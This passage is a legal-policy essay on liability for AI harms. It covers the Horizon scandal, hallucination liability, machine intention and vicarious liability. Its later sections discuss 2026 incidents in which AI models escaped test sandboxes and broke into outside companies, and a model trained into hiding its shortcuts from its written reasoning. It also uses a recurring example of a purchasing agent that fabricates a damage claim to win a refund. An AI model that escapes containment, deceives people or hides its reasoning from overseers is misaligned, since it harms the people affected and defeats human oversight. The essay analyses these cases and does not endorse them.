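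The presumption gave the Post Office little incentive to investigate. Evidence of bugs would have weakened its prosecutions, and the Post Office could often make sub-postmasters repay the missing money, so some errors brought it income. In 2013 one of its outside lawyers, Simon Clarke, warned it in writing after hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from meetings about Horizon's faults. He had also been told of advice that information nobody wrote down would not have to be disclosed. This is unusually direct evidence of the behaviour the economic models predict, although it concerns the organisation that used the software rather than the one that built it.

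A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or disclose its problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024, but it left in place the presumption that computers work correctly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption, and suggested exempting routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any change.

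If prosecutors had to prove that complex software is reliable, they would value test records, because a case might fail without them. The requirement would also make some honest prosecutions slower and more expensive, which is a good reason to exempt simple devices. But a sub-postmaster accused of theft needed the old rule far more than a driver who can ask for a blood test.

### When does making the operator pay work?

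Making users liable can work well if they can check what the system does. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model a professional, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system that sometimes makes things up. The system is reliable with some probability, and otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check an answer before acting on it.

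The figures below come from one of the paper's illustrations, with its units read as thousands of dollars. An operation is worth $4,000 to the doctor. For 30% of patients, it would do $20,000 of harm and cost the doctor another $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and exposes 80% of made-up answers. If the doctor sees 1,000 patients and the AI is reliable half the time, it recommends operating on 525 who would benefit and 75 who would be harmed. If the doctor checks every such recommendation and ignores those that fail, the numbers fall to 385 and 15.

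| | Doctor trusts the AI | Doctor checks the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total value, after harm to patients | $600,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Doctor's gain if the doctor pays for harm | $600,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Doctor's gain if the developer pays for harm | $2,100,000 | $1,420,000 |

If the doctor is liable for the harm, the doctor gains what society gains, and so has a reason to check the AI's answers. If the developer is liable instead, the doctor does better by trusting the AI without checking, and the developer pays for the harm to all 75 patients.

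If the doctor is liable, however, the developer stops improving the system. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers know how accurate this type of technology generally is but can't see whether a particular developer has improved on it. The developer therefore can't charge more for better accuracy, and it doesn't pay for mistakes either. Even when the developer is liable, it can have less reason to improve accuracy if the doctor checks for errors. Each extra percentage point of accuracy saves the developer an average of $30 per patient in damages if the doctor doesn't check, but only $6 if the doctor does, because the doctor catches most of the errors.

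The better rule depends on how reliable the AI already is. With the paper's figures, making the doctor liable gives the better result if the AI is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time before the developer invests in it. Below that range, the doctor wouldn't use the AI. Above that range, the improvements a liable developer would make are worth more than the doctor's checks, and once reliability passes 89%, even a liable doctor stops checking.

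If a system's accuracy were public, making the operator liable would give both sides the right incentives, because a developer could charge more for a better system. Published test results could make accuracy public, provided buyers could trust them. In an earlier model, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary products, but only if users have enough money to pay for the harm they cause. If they don't, it may be better for the manufacturer to cover the rest. Few drivers could pay the driver's share of the Key Largo damages, about $86 million.

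De Chiara and colleagues also assume that users can practically check the AI's output. A doctor can usually take a few minutes to look up a study that the AI cites, but a driver has much less time, since a car at 62 miles per hour covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. Sub-postmasters had no way to check Horizon's records, so making them liable couldn't have prevented its errors. De Chiara and colleagues also treat the chance of catching an error as fixed, whereas the research that Elish cites suggests that people supervise a machine less well as it takes over more of the work. If so, the case for making users liable weakens as the technology improves, even before users decide to stop checking.

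A compromise would be to hold the developer liable only if the user checked the output. De Chiara and colleagues find that this encourages too much checking. In the example, the doctor would keep checking until the AI was about 93% reliable, rather than stopping at 89%. The rule could also make the checks pointless. If a court can confirm that the doctor checked but not what the check found, a doctor who cares little about reputation may check only for legal protection, then operate even after finding that the answer was made up.

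### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. This is usually the manufacturer or software developer. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

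The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. They remain responsible for things like insurance, and they must take over if the car prompts them to with enough notice, after which they are an ordinary driver again. Because responsibility still shifts back to the person, a developer may benefit from making the car prompt a handover too readily. But before regulators authorise the car, they can test whether its prompts are clear and early enough.

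Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer, which has money and experience, investigates the software so that victims don't have to.

The Act also makes it an offence for the responsible company to give regulators false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information it must provide. The penalties are higher if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and senior managers can be prosecuted too. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Separate inspectors investigate accidents to find the causes rather than to assign blame, much as aviation investigators do.

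Like the disclosure duties discussed earlier, this offence could discourage a company from learning about risks. However, the company also has to show that its car is safe before anyone can use it as a self-driving vehicle. There is little evidence yet of how well this works, because in 2025 the government aimed to bring the full Act into force only in the second half of 2027.

The protection for users applies only to cars that don't need monitoring, so it wouldn't have protected Vasquez in her test car or McGee in his Tesla. A company that sells its system as driver assistance avoids the duties of an authorised company, and the driver remains responsible. But the Act restricts terms such as "self-driving" in advertising for cars without authorisation, which makes it harder for a company to encourage drivers to rely on a system and then blame them for doing so.

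## What follows when the AI itself is treated as having acted intentionally?

Someone harmed by an AI system could also argue that the system itself acted intentionally. Software has no money and can't go to prison, so this argument helps only if it makes a person or company liable. Whether it does depends on what a court accepts as an intention and who is legally responsible for it.

### Can software intend anything?

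Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's AI systems lack intentions of the kind people have. They worry that when a wrong requires intention, a company could avoid liability by replacing an employee with a program. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require proof that a human acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

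This proposal would make it easier for American public figures to win defamation suits over what chatbots say. They must now prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a senator, probably no human knew. Under the proposal, the senator could win by showing that the developer had been careless in choosing training data or testing the model. Ayres and Balkin argue that the stricter requirement exists so that people aren't afraid to speak, and that a chatbot has no such fear. But its developer might fear lawsuits and could train the chatbot to refuse questions about politicians, so users would lose accurate answers along with false ones.

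Ramakrishnan thinks an agent has an intention if it can pursue ends in service of its goals. The disagreement affects developers less than one might expect, because he would also ask whether the developer had been careful.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts don't need to decide whether machines really have intentions. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. In 1954, a Virginia court held a man to a contract to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. For example, a court might hold a business to a contract that its AI agent negotiated without finding anyone guilty of a crime when the same agent lies.

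*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that an agent's apparent purpose can also be evidence about the people who built it. If the party-supplies agent invents damage claims whenever a bill is over budget, that is a good reason to examine what its developer rewarded during training, but it doesn't prove that the developer wanted the lies.

Criminal law is harder to adapt, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind and somebody to punish. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an AI agent that commits a crime by hiring people through gig-work websites to do one innocent-looking job each. If the user asked only for something lawful, there may be nobody with a guilty mind.

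Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered royal grounds in 2021 with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. His chatbot companion had called the plan "very wise". Krook thinks a human who said that would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge reached no conclusion about the chatbot's culpability and didn't focus on its developer's liability. Calling the chatbot an accessory would have punished no one, so Krook prefers new offences for users, hired workers and developers.

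### A definition that someone could test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention precisely enough to test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payout but not the damage to the car.

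The formal version compares two expected scores:

E[score from the action taken] ≤ E[score from an alternative action, with the outcome held fixed]

"Held fixed" means that the outcome happens just as it would have after the original action. If the alternative then scores at least as well, causing that outcome was the agent's reason for acting. A further condition removes any outcome that isn't needed for the alternative to score that well, so side effects don't count as intended just because they accompany a real reason.

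Suppose the party-supplies agent loses one point for every dollar over budget. The bill is $900 and the budget is $600, so it scores −300 if it sends no complaint. Its false complaint brings a $300 refund and raises its score to 0. The table shows what it would score by staying silent if various outcomes were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Score for staying silent | Did the agent intend it? |
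|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds $300 | 0 | Yes |
| The shopkeeper believes the goods arrived broken, and so pays | 0 | Yes |
| The shopkeeper can't pay the rent that month | −300 | No |

The shopkeeper's false belief counts as intended because it is the means of getting the refund. This is close to what the tort of deceit requires, but the test doesn't measure whether the agent knew its statement was false. An agent that honestly mistook a picture of intact plates for broken ones would get the same results in the table.

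The definition also covers fewer side effects than the law does. Ayres and Balkin cite the rule that someone who knows a result is substantially certain counts as having wanted it. Under that rule, Bob intentionally destroyed Alice's car. Their own proposal also covers consequences that are merely foreseeable. This matters for AI safety because an agent can do great harm while pursuing a harmless goal, and a court that used only the narrow definition would treat much of that harm as accidental.

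Ward and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, in which an observer changes the circumstances and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They tried this on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, the model intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance.

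The test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence alerted the model to the danger by naming the explosive.

An expert witness could test the purchasing agent the same way, by telling a copy of it that the shop had already refunded the $300 and seeing whether it still complained. The expert would need the version of the model that sent the original message, and would have to repeat the test with different wording to avoid mistakes like the one with the explosives.

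### Making developers pay for a model's torts

Several scholars propose holding users and developers vicariously liable for AI systems, as employers are for their staff. The victim would have to show that what the system did would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that the system was acting for the defendant. The defendant would then have to pay, however careful they had been.

This approach helps when evidence is scarce, because the victim wouldn't need to know what the developer tested or what its managers had read. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability by staying ignorant. The approach would also help people whom negligence law doesn't protect. Ramakrishnan imagines a shop's security agent that wrongly locks in a customer it suspects of stealing. Courts generally protect people from false imprisonment only if it is intentional, so the customer may have no claim against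 a developer that carelessly failed to test the agent. If the developer had to answer for the agent's own "intentional" tort, the customer could recover damages.

The employment analogy works less well when an agent does something unrelated to its task, which lawyers call a "frolic" when an employee does it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would apply this idea to agents that drift from what their users authorised, and combine it with strict product liability. One of Yao's cases shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has departed from its task. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, to sponsor an event there. He couldn't afford it, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

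The agent was still trying to get Heyneman into Davos, so a court might well decide that it was doing its job badly rather than pursuing something else. Vicarious liability would probably not cover the unrelated fraud in Ramakrishnan's original party example. The rule would therefore be weakest for behaviour least related to the agent's task. Agents do sometimes act in ways nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into another company's systems in July 2026. A developer would benefit from evidence that its agent had been pursuing its own aim.

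Vicarious liability also doesn't cover a model that has left its developer's control. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights without training it to avoid harmful answers. Someone downloads the model and asks about a neighbour, and it falsely answers that the neighbour is a convicted arsonist. The model is running on a stranger's computer for the stranger's purposes, so it isn't acting for the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the model to a young person who gets job training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else, for which the charity isn't vicariously liable. If vicarious liability were the only rule, a developer could avoid liability by giving away a dangerous model.

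Splitting a service between two models could also reduce the developer's liability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells a chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal, and the chatbot keeps a record of the conversation. A week later, she asks a different chatbot on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it tells her how high they are. The second chatbot had no information suggesting she was at risk, so it wasn't "negligent", and the developer isn't vicariously liable. The developer might have been liable if she had asked the first chatbot.

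A developer could reduce this danger by passing warnings between its chatbots, but vicarious liability might discourage it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 users a year are hurt this way and each injury costs $2 million. If the chatbots don't share warnings, the developer pays nothing. If they do, the second chatbot gives a safe answer to 20 of these users but still fails the other 10. It counts as negligent in those 10 cases because it had the warning, so the developer pays $20 million even though sharing warnings prevented two-thirds of the injuries.

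Under an ordinary negligence rule, a court could ask whether the developer should have shared the warnings. If so, a developer that hadn't shared them would owe $40 million for the 20 injuries it could have prevented, while one that had shared them and otherwise taken reasonable care would owe nothing. A court could try to solve the problem within vicarious liability by treating all the chatbots on one website as a single agent. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could then put them on separate websites.

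The rule can also affect which safeguard a developer chooses. Suppose a model could help with cyberattacks. Its developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access. If courts look for negligence in the model's behaviour, the developer has a reason to prefer training, even if identity checks would prevent more attacks.

Judging whether a model was negligent is difficult. One proposal is to compare its error rate with that of competent humans doing the same work. But if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate is also theirs, so the model can never fail the comparison. And if a general-purpose assistant runs a house and accidentally burns it down, it isn't clear which humans to compare it with.

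These examples are a strong argument against relying on vicarious liability alone, but a weaker one against combining it with negligence, because a victim could then use whichever rule fitted. Even with both rules, the developer in the chatbot example would have to weigh the $20 million it would owe under vicarious liability against its possible liability for not sharing warnings. Its decision would depend on how often courts noticed that warnings had been withheld.

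### A duty based on crimes and torts

Ramakrishnan would instead keep the focus on the developer's own conduct but widen the developer's duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. He draws on his work with colleagues on designing AI agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that more capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal for a person.

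In the party-supplies case, the shopkeeper could recover his $300 by showing that the agent's message would have been fraud if a human had sent it, and that a careful developer would have tested for this or prevented it. Ordinary negligence law would probably deny him the money because his loss was only financial. The developer would have a defence if it had tested the agent properly, but would have no such defence under vicarious liability.

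Ramakrishnan thinks a broader duty, though simpler, would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing any financial loss, they could face claims over harmless business decisions. A duty to avoid causing severe emotional distress might let users sue when a company retires a chatbot they have become attached to. He also rejects a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, because someone who teaches a teenager to code shouldn't usually be liable if the teenager later commits fraud online.

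He gives several reasons for singling out AI developers. They made the agent, including its tendency to misbehave, whereas an employer only hires its staff. Many have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, and governments may have regulated them less as a result. People who deal with an agent also depend on its developer's care, because they can't check whether the agent is honest. The promises are the weakest of these reasons, since a victim may never have heard of them. The first reason is more persuasive, and it would also apply to companies that never promised anything.

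A limited duty of care could also apply to other companies, such as a testing firm that grossly failed to check an agent for fraud. Vicarious liability wouldn't cover that firm, because it isn't the agent's employer in any sense. Ramakrishnan suggests that non-profit safety testers might need immunity instead. This seems sensible because a tester that could be sued for missing a problem might decline to examine the most dangerous models.

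Courts would still have to decide when an agent's behaviour matches a wrong that requires a state of mind, so the proposal doesn't avoid the question of machine intention. It does reduce what depends on the answer, because a court that finds the agent's behaviour fraudulent must still find the developer careless before anyone pays. (The malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence cases would make carelessness easier to prove.)

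The duty should encourage developers to test for fraud and similar behaviour, since a good testing record would be their main defence. But it wouldn't remove the risk that a bad result leads to punitive damages.

### Laws against blaming the machine

California has already restricted the argument that an AI acted alone. Its legislature passed AB 316 in September 2025, and the bill became law on October 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone "may not assert" that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

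The law may be less powerful than its simplicity suggests. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The Senate amended the bill in early September to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature (2025). A developer can't tell a jury that the purchasing agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the false photograph. It can also blame the host for ticking the box. Because developers can't blame the AI, AB 316 may even make them more eager to blame users.

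How much the law changes will depend on how precisely a developer has to foresee the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. If it's enough to foresee that shopping agents sometimes lie, AB 316 closes most of the loophole. If the developer must have foreseen a fake photograph of broken plates, a company that never ran the test could still benefit from its ignorance. Yao points out that even under the general standard, knowing that agents can misbehave doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame between developer and user.

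California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan quotes its definition of these risks, which includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition applies only to risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, so the harm from a false refund claim is far too small to qualify. New York's RAISE Act defines critical harm similarly. These laws require developers to plan for dangerous behaviour in advance, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they had never thought of it.

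The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would go further and make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if its system injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in an adult human of sound mind. Its sponsors wanted to cover accidental harm that the user never intended, according to What's Up Newp (2025). The court would presume that the AI had the required state of mind if a person who acted in a similar way would have had it. The developer could try to disprove this, but it couldn't argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

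The shopkeeper would seem to have a good case under this bill, but it applies only if the AI's conduct wasn't a consequence of the user's negligence. If a jury decided that the host had been careless to let the agent send messages unsupervised, the developer would escape this form of liability. Because the loss was only financial, the host might owe nothing either, and the shopkeeper could lose because both the developer and the host were at fault.

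The bill also protects a developer completely if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. For example, if a self-driving car drove as well as a careful person, its developer would owe nothing for a crash, even if a cheap software update would have prevented it. The developer would have a reason to measure its system against human performance and keep the results, but little reason to make the system safer than that. The protection would also apply to claims under existing law, so some victims could have weaker claims than they do now.

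The previous year's version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), was narrower but gave developers less protection. It covered only injuries to people who weren't using the system, and only very large models, generally those costing more than $100 million to train. Meeting the human standard was a defence only to strict liability, so a victim could still have sued for negligence. The 2026 bill's defences still refer to "covered" models, but its text no longer defines the term, so which models the defences apply to could be disputed.

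A House committee held the 2025 version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) lists the Senate's version as dead. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the 2026 bill in March, but its letter described a law about harm to non-users, which was the scope of the older text. LegiPlex (2026) lists the 2026 bill only as introduced.

Congress is considering similar ideas in two bills, neither of which is law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but it is only a discussion draft and its wording may change. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

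A Chinese court has taken a different approach, according to press reports from January 2026. A chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the company behind it. The Hangzhou Internet Court reportedly held that an AI isn't a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and that the company hadn't made the promise either. It applied a fault-based rule instead of strict product liability and found that the company had taken reasonable care, partly because it had warned users about errors. The user got nothing. Like Ayres and Balkin, the court judged the conduct of the people responsible for the AI, but it did so without first attributing an intention to the chatbot.

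### Would the law reward hiding a model's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the purchasing agent had written that the goods were fine but that a damage claim would bring the total under budget. If the developer had saved this text, the shopkeeper's lawyer could request it in discovery and use it to show the agent knew its claim was false. The more a case depends on such text, the more a developer gains by making sure it doesn't exist.

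A developer can accidentally train a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

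Applying this result to the law is an inference, because the penalty came from training, not from a court. Legal liability affects the developer, which can choose how to respond. It might keep the reasoning readable because engineers need it to find faults. But it might also train the model to avoid incriminating statements, or delete the reasoning after a few days. Even if nobody meant to deceive, a lawyer might ask engineers to make the logs sound less alarming, and the engineers might not realise they were also making them less accurate.

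The effect would depend on who has to prove what. Suppose 100 agents send false damage claims, each causing a loss of $1 million. If the developer saves the agents' reasoning, the records will show that 40 agents knew the truth and 60 made honest mistakes. If the developer deletes the reasoning, victims can use other evidence to prove knowledge in only 10 cases.

| Rule | Developer pays if it saves the reasoning | Developer pays if it deletes the reasoning |
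|---|---|---|
| Victim must prove that the agent knew | $40 million | $10 million |
| Court presumes knowledge from behaviour | $40 million | $100 million |

Deleting the reasoning saves the developer $30 million under the first rule. Under the second, which resembles the presumption in the Rhode Island bill, deletion costs the developer $60 million, because it needs the reasoning to show that the 60 agents made honest mistakes.

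The presumption would still reward a developer whose model wrote innocent explanations for everything it did, because the developer would pay nothing if courts accepted them all. Courts therefore shouldn't rely heavily on what a model writes about its own motives. Yao would use as the main evidence the record of the interaction, including the user's instructions and the steps the agent took. If the agent wrote that it had misread a photograph, an expert could give a copy of the agent the same photograph with a clear statement that the goods were intact, and see whether it still requested the refund.

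## When does the developer count as having known or intended the harm?

Punitive damages and most serious criminal charges depend on what people at the developer knew or wanted, even if records of an agent's reasoning show that the agent lied. It can be hard to say what a developer "knew". In 2026, for example, several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. People had decided how to run the tests, but nobody had ordered the break-ins.

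### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards, inside an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the open internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models got out on 9 July and two days later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face itself shut down the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible on 21 July.

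According to KQED's summary, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Early accounts said the models were trying to steal the answers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,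 had a similar incident while testing Claude, but that the institute's testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### Rogue model, misconfiguration or foreseeable result?

News reports described OpenAI's models as having gone rogue (e.g. Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya used a milder label, "harm without malicious intent". Both labels describe what the models did, so a court could learn little from them about whether OpenAI knew of or intended the harm.

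In July, Anthropic blamed its cyber incidents mainly on the test set-up, calling them closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also classified them as a malfunction. But in September Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

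That correction was useful to other developers, but it could hurt Anthropic in a later case. A misconfiguration is an ordinary mistake that staff can fix, but if Anthropic knows that its models may press on despite signs that a target is real, it can't safely rely on telling them that everything is simulated. However, the recklessness Anthropic described was in the models' behavior, which doesn't necessarily mean that the company was reckless.

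Other labels describe the people's conduct. Cohen and colleagues quote a view that the Hugging Face break-in was "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had chosen to turn off the safeguards. The Iowa Attorney General said OpenAI had badly managed a security test, which sounds like negligence. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability by itself also suggests only negligence, since recklessness requires that someone at OpenAI was aware of the risk.

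Turning off a model's safeguards during a test doesn't by itself prove recklessness. Anthropic says this is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, and testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to attack anything. A court would have to look at what else the developer did to contain the model. If judges treated turning off safeguards as reckless in every case, developers might leave them on during tests and learn less about their most dangerous models.

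### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, creates crimes and also lets some victims sue. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a crime, but there was no known criminal case about hacking by an autonomous agent. The Act's main provisions require different states of mind.

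| Provision | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional access | None required |
| (a)(4), fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Access must further the fraud and obtain something of value |
| (a)(5)(A), damaging code | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intentional access | Reckless damage |
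| (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intentional access | None required, but there must be damage and loss |

Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be liable under (a)(5)(B) if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and left it some connection to the outside world. But that provision requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. A developer that recklessly lets a model escape hasn't necessarily intended to enter anyone's computer. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the model's access as the developer's own.

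The parties may also dispute whether there was damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a file may not qualify. If it doesn't, that would leave the provision on obtaining information, which has no recklessness standard.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program designed to copy itself from computer to computer without attracting attention. It spread faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Under the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act at the time, prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage.

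Under the Morris case, a programmer can't escape liability just because a program spread without further instructions or did more harm than planned. Cohen and colleagues think the case supports liability whether one blames a rogue model or human hubris. That conclusion seems premature, because Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, while OpenAI apparently wanted its models to attack targets inside a test. The case doesn't settle whether a developer who wants a model to hack something also intends the access it eventually gains.

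Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court found the allegations of intent against Porsche adequate, after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. But Porsche had meant to send the update to the car. Alston & Bird would ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result of the instructions an agent received. Using that test for a criminal charge would greatly stretch the meaning of "intentionally".

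A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity may be more relevant. Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon using customers' passwords, and Amazon alleged that the agent kept doing so after Amazon expressly withdrew permission. The court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, and focused on the withdrawn permission rather than on whether a human had directed each visit. It issued an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. By similar reasoning, a developer that discovers its agents inside a stranger's system and leaves them running is in much more legal trouble than one that hasn't noticed.

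This gives developers a mixed incentive to monitor their agents. Monitoring lets them stop a break-in, but it also establishes when they knew about it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after hearing from Hugging Face. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not having known helps OpenAI, but California treats it as evidence of poor monitoring.

Victims also can't sue under the Act for the negligent design of software. They could bring an ordinary negligence claim instead, but might have trouble recovering purely financial losses.

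British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Another offence in the Act covers recklessly impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knew that the act was unauthorised. So in both countries, recklessly letting a model escape is hard to prosecute as hacking. In June 2026 President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritise cases involving AI, but his order can't change what they have to prove.

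### Can anyone intend what an opaque model does?

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests based on intent would fail when applied to opaque AI. Courts usually infer what people intended from what they did and why. If nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions, its behaviour is poor evidence of what its developer or user intended.

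Suppose a bank tells a trading model to maximise profits, and the model learns to post encouraging news about shares it has just bought. A human trader who did this deliberately might be guilty of market manipulation. But the bank's staff may have wanted only profits, and may not be able to tell why the model posted the news. If the law requires intent, the bank could escape liability, and would have less reason to use a model that people can understand.

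The usual reply is that courts can judge the decisions people made. Even without knowing how OpenAI's models planned their attack, a court can ask who approved the test environment, what that person had read about its weaknesses, and who was watching the logs. Bathaee's own solution is similar. He would ask whether the people who deployed a model were negligent when it is opaque and largely unsupervised, and rely more on intent when it is transparent or closely supervised.

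This answer works well for negligence, and often for recklessness. It doesn't help much when an offence requires intent, because an honest investigation of everyone involved may find that nobody intended the harm. Human decisions can also become hard to trace if the company doesn't record them.

### Choosing not to know

A developer can't always protect itself by avoiding the facts. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems but didn't mention the copying. The Court held that the company had been wilfully blind to the patent.

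Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reports that an agent seems to have reached the internet from a sealed test, and a manager cancels the log review for fear of what it would show. A court might treat that manager as having known about the escape. The doctrine wouldn't apply if the manager had never thought of reviewing the logs, because the Supreme Court said that neither negligence nor recklessness is enough. The doctrine discourages developers from ignoring a strong suspicion, but does little to make them look for problems they don't yet suspect.

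It also substitutes for knowledge, not intent, so it may not satisfy a law that requires intentional access. It can also be hard to decide whose knowledge counts. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew, but other courts have hesitated to piece together a company's intent in this way. If one team knows that a model tries to escape and another knows that the test environment leaks, a prosecutor may struggle to show that anyone understood the danger.

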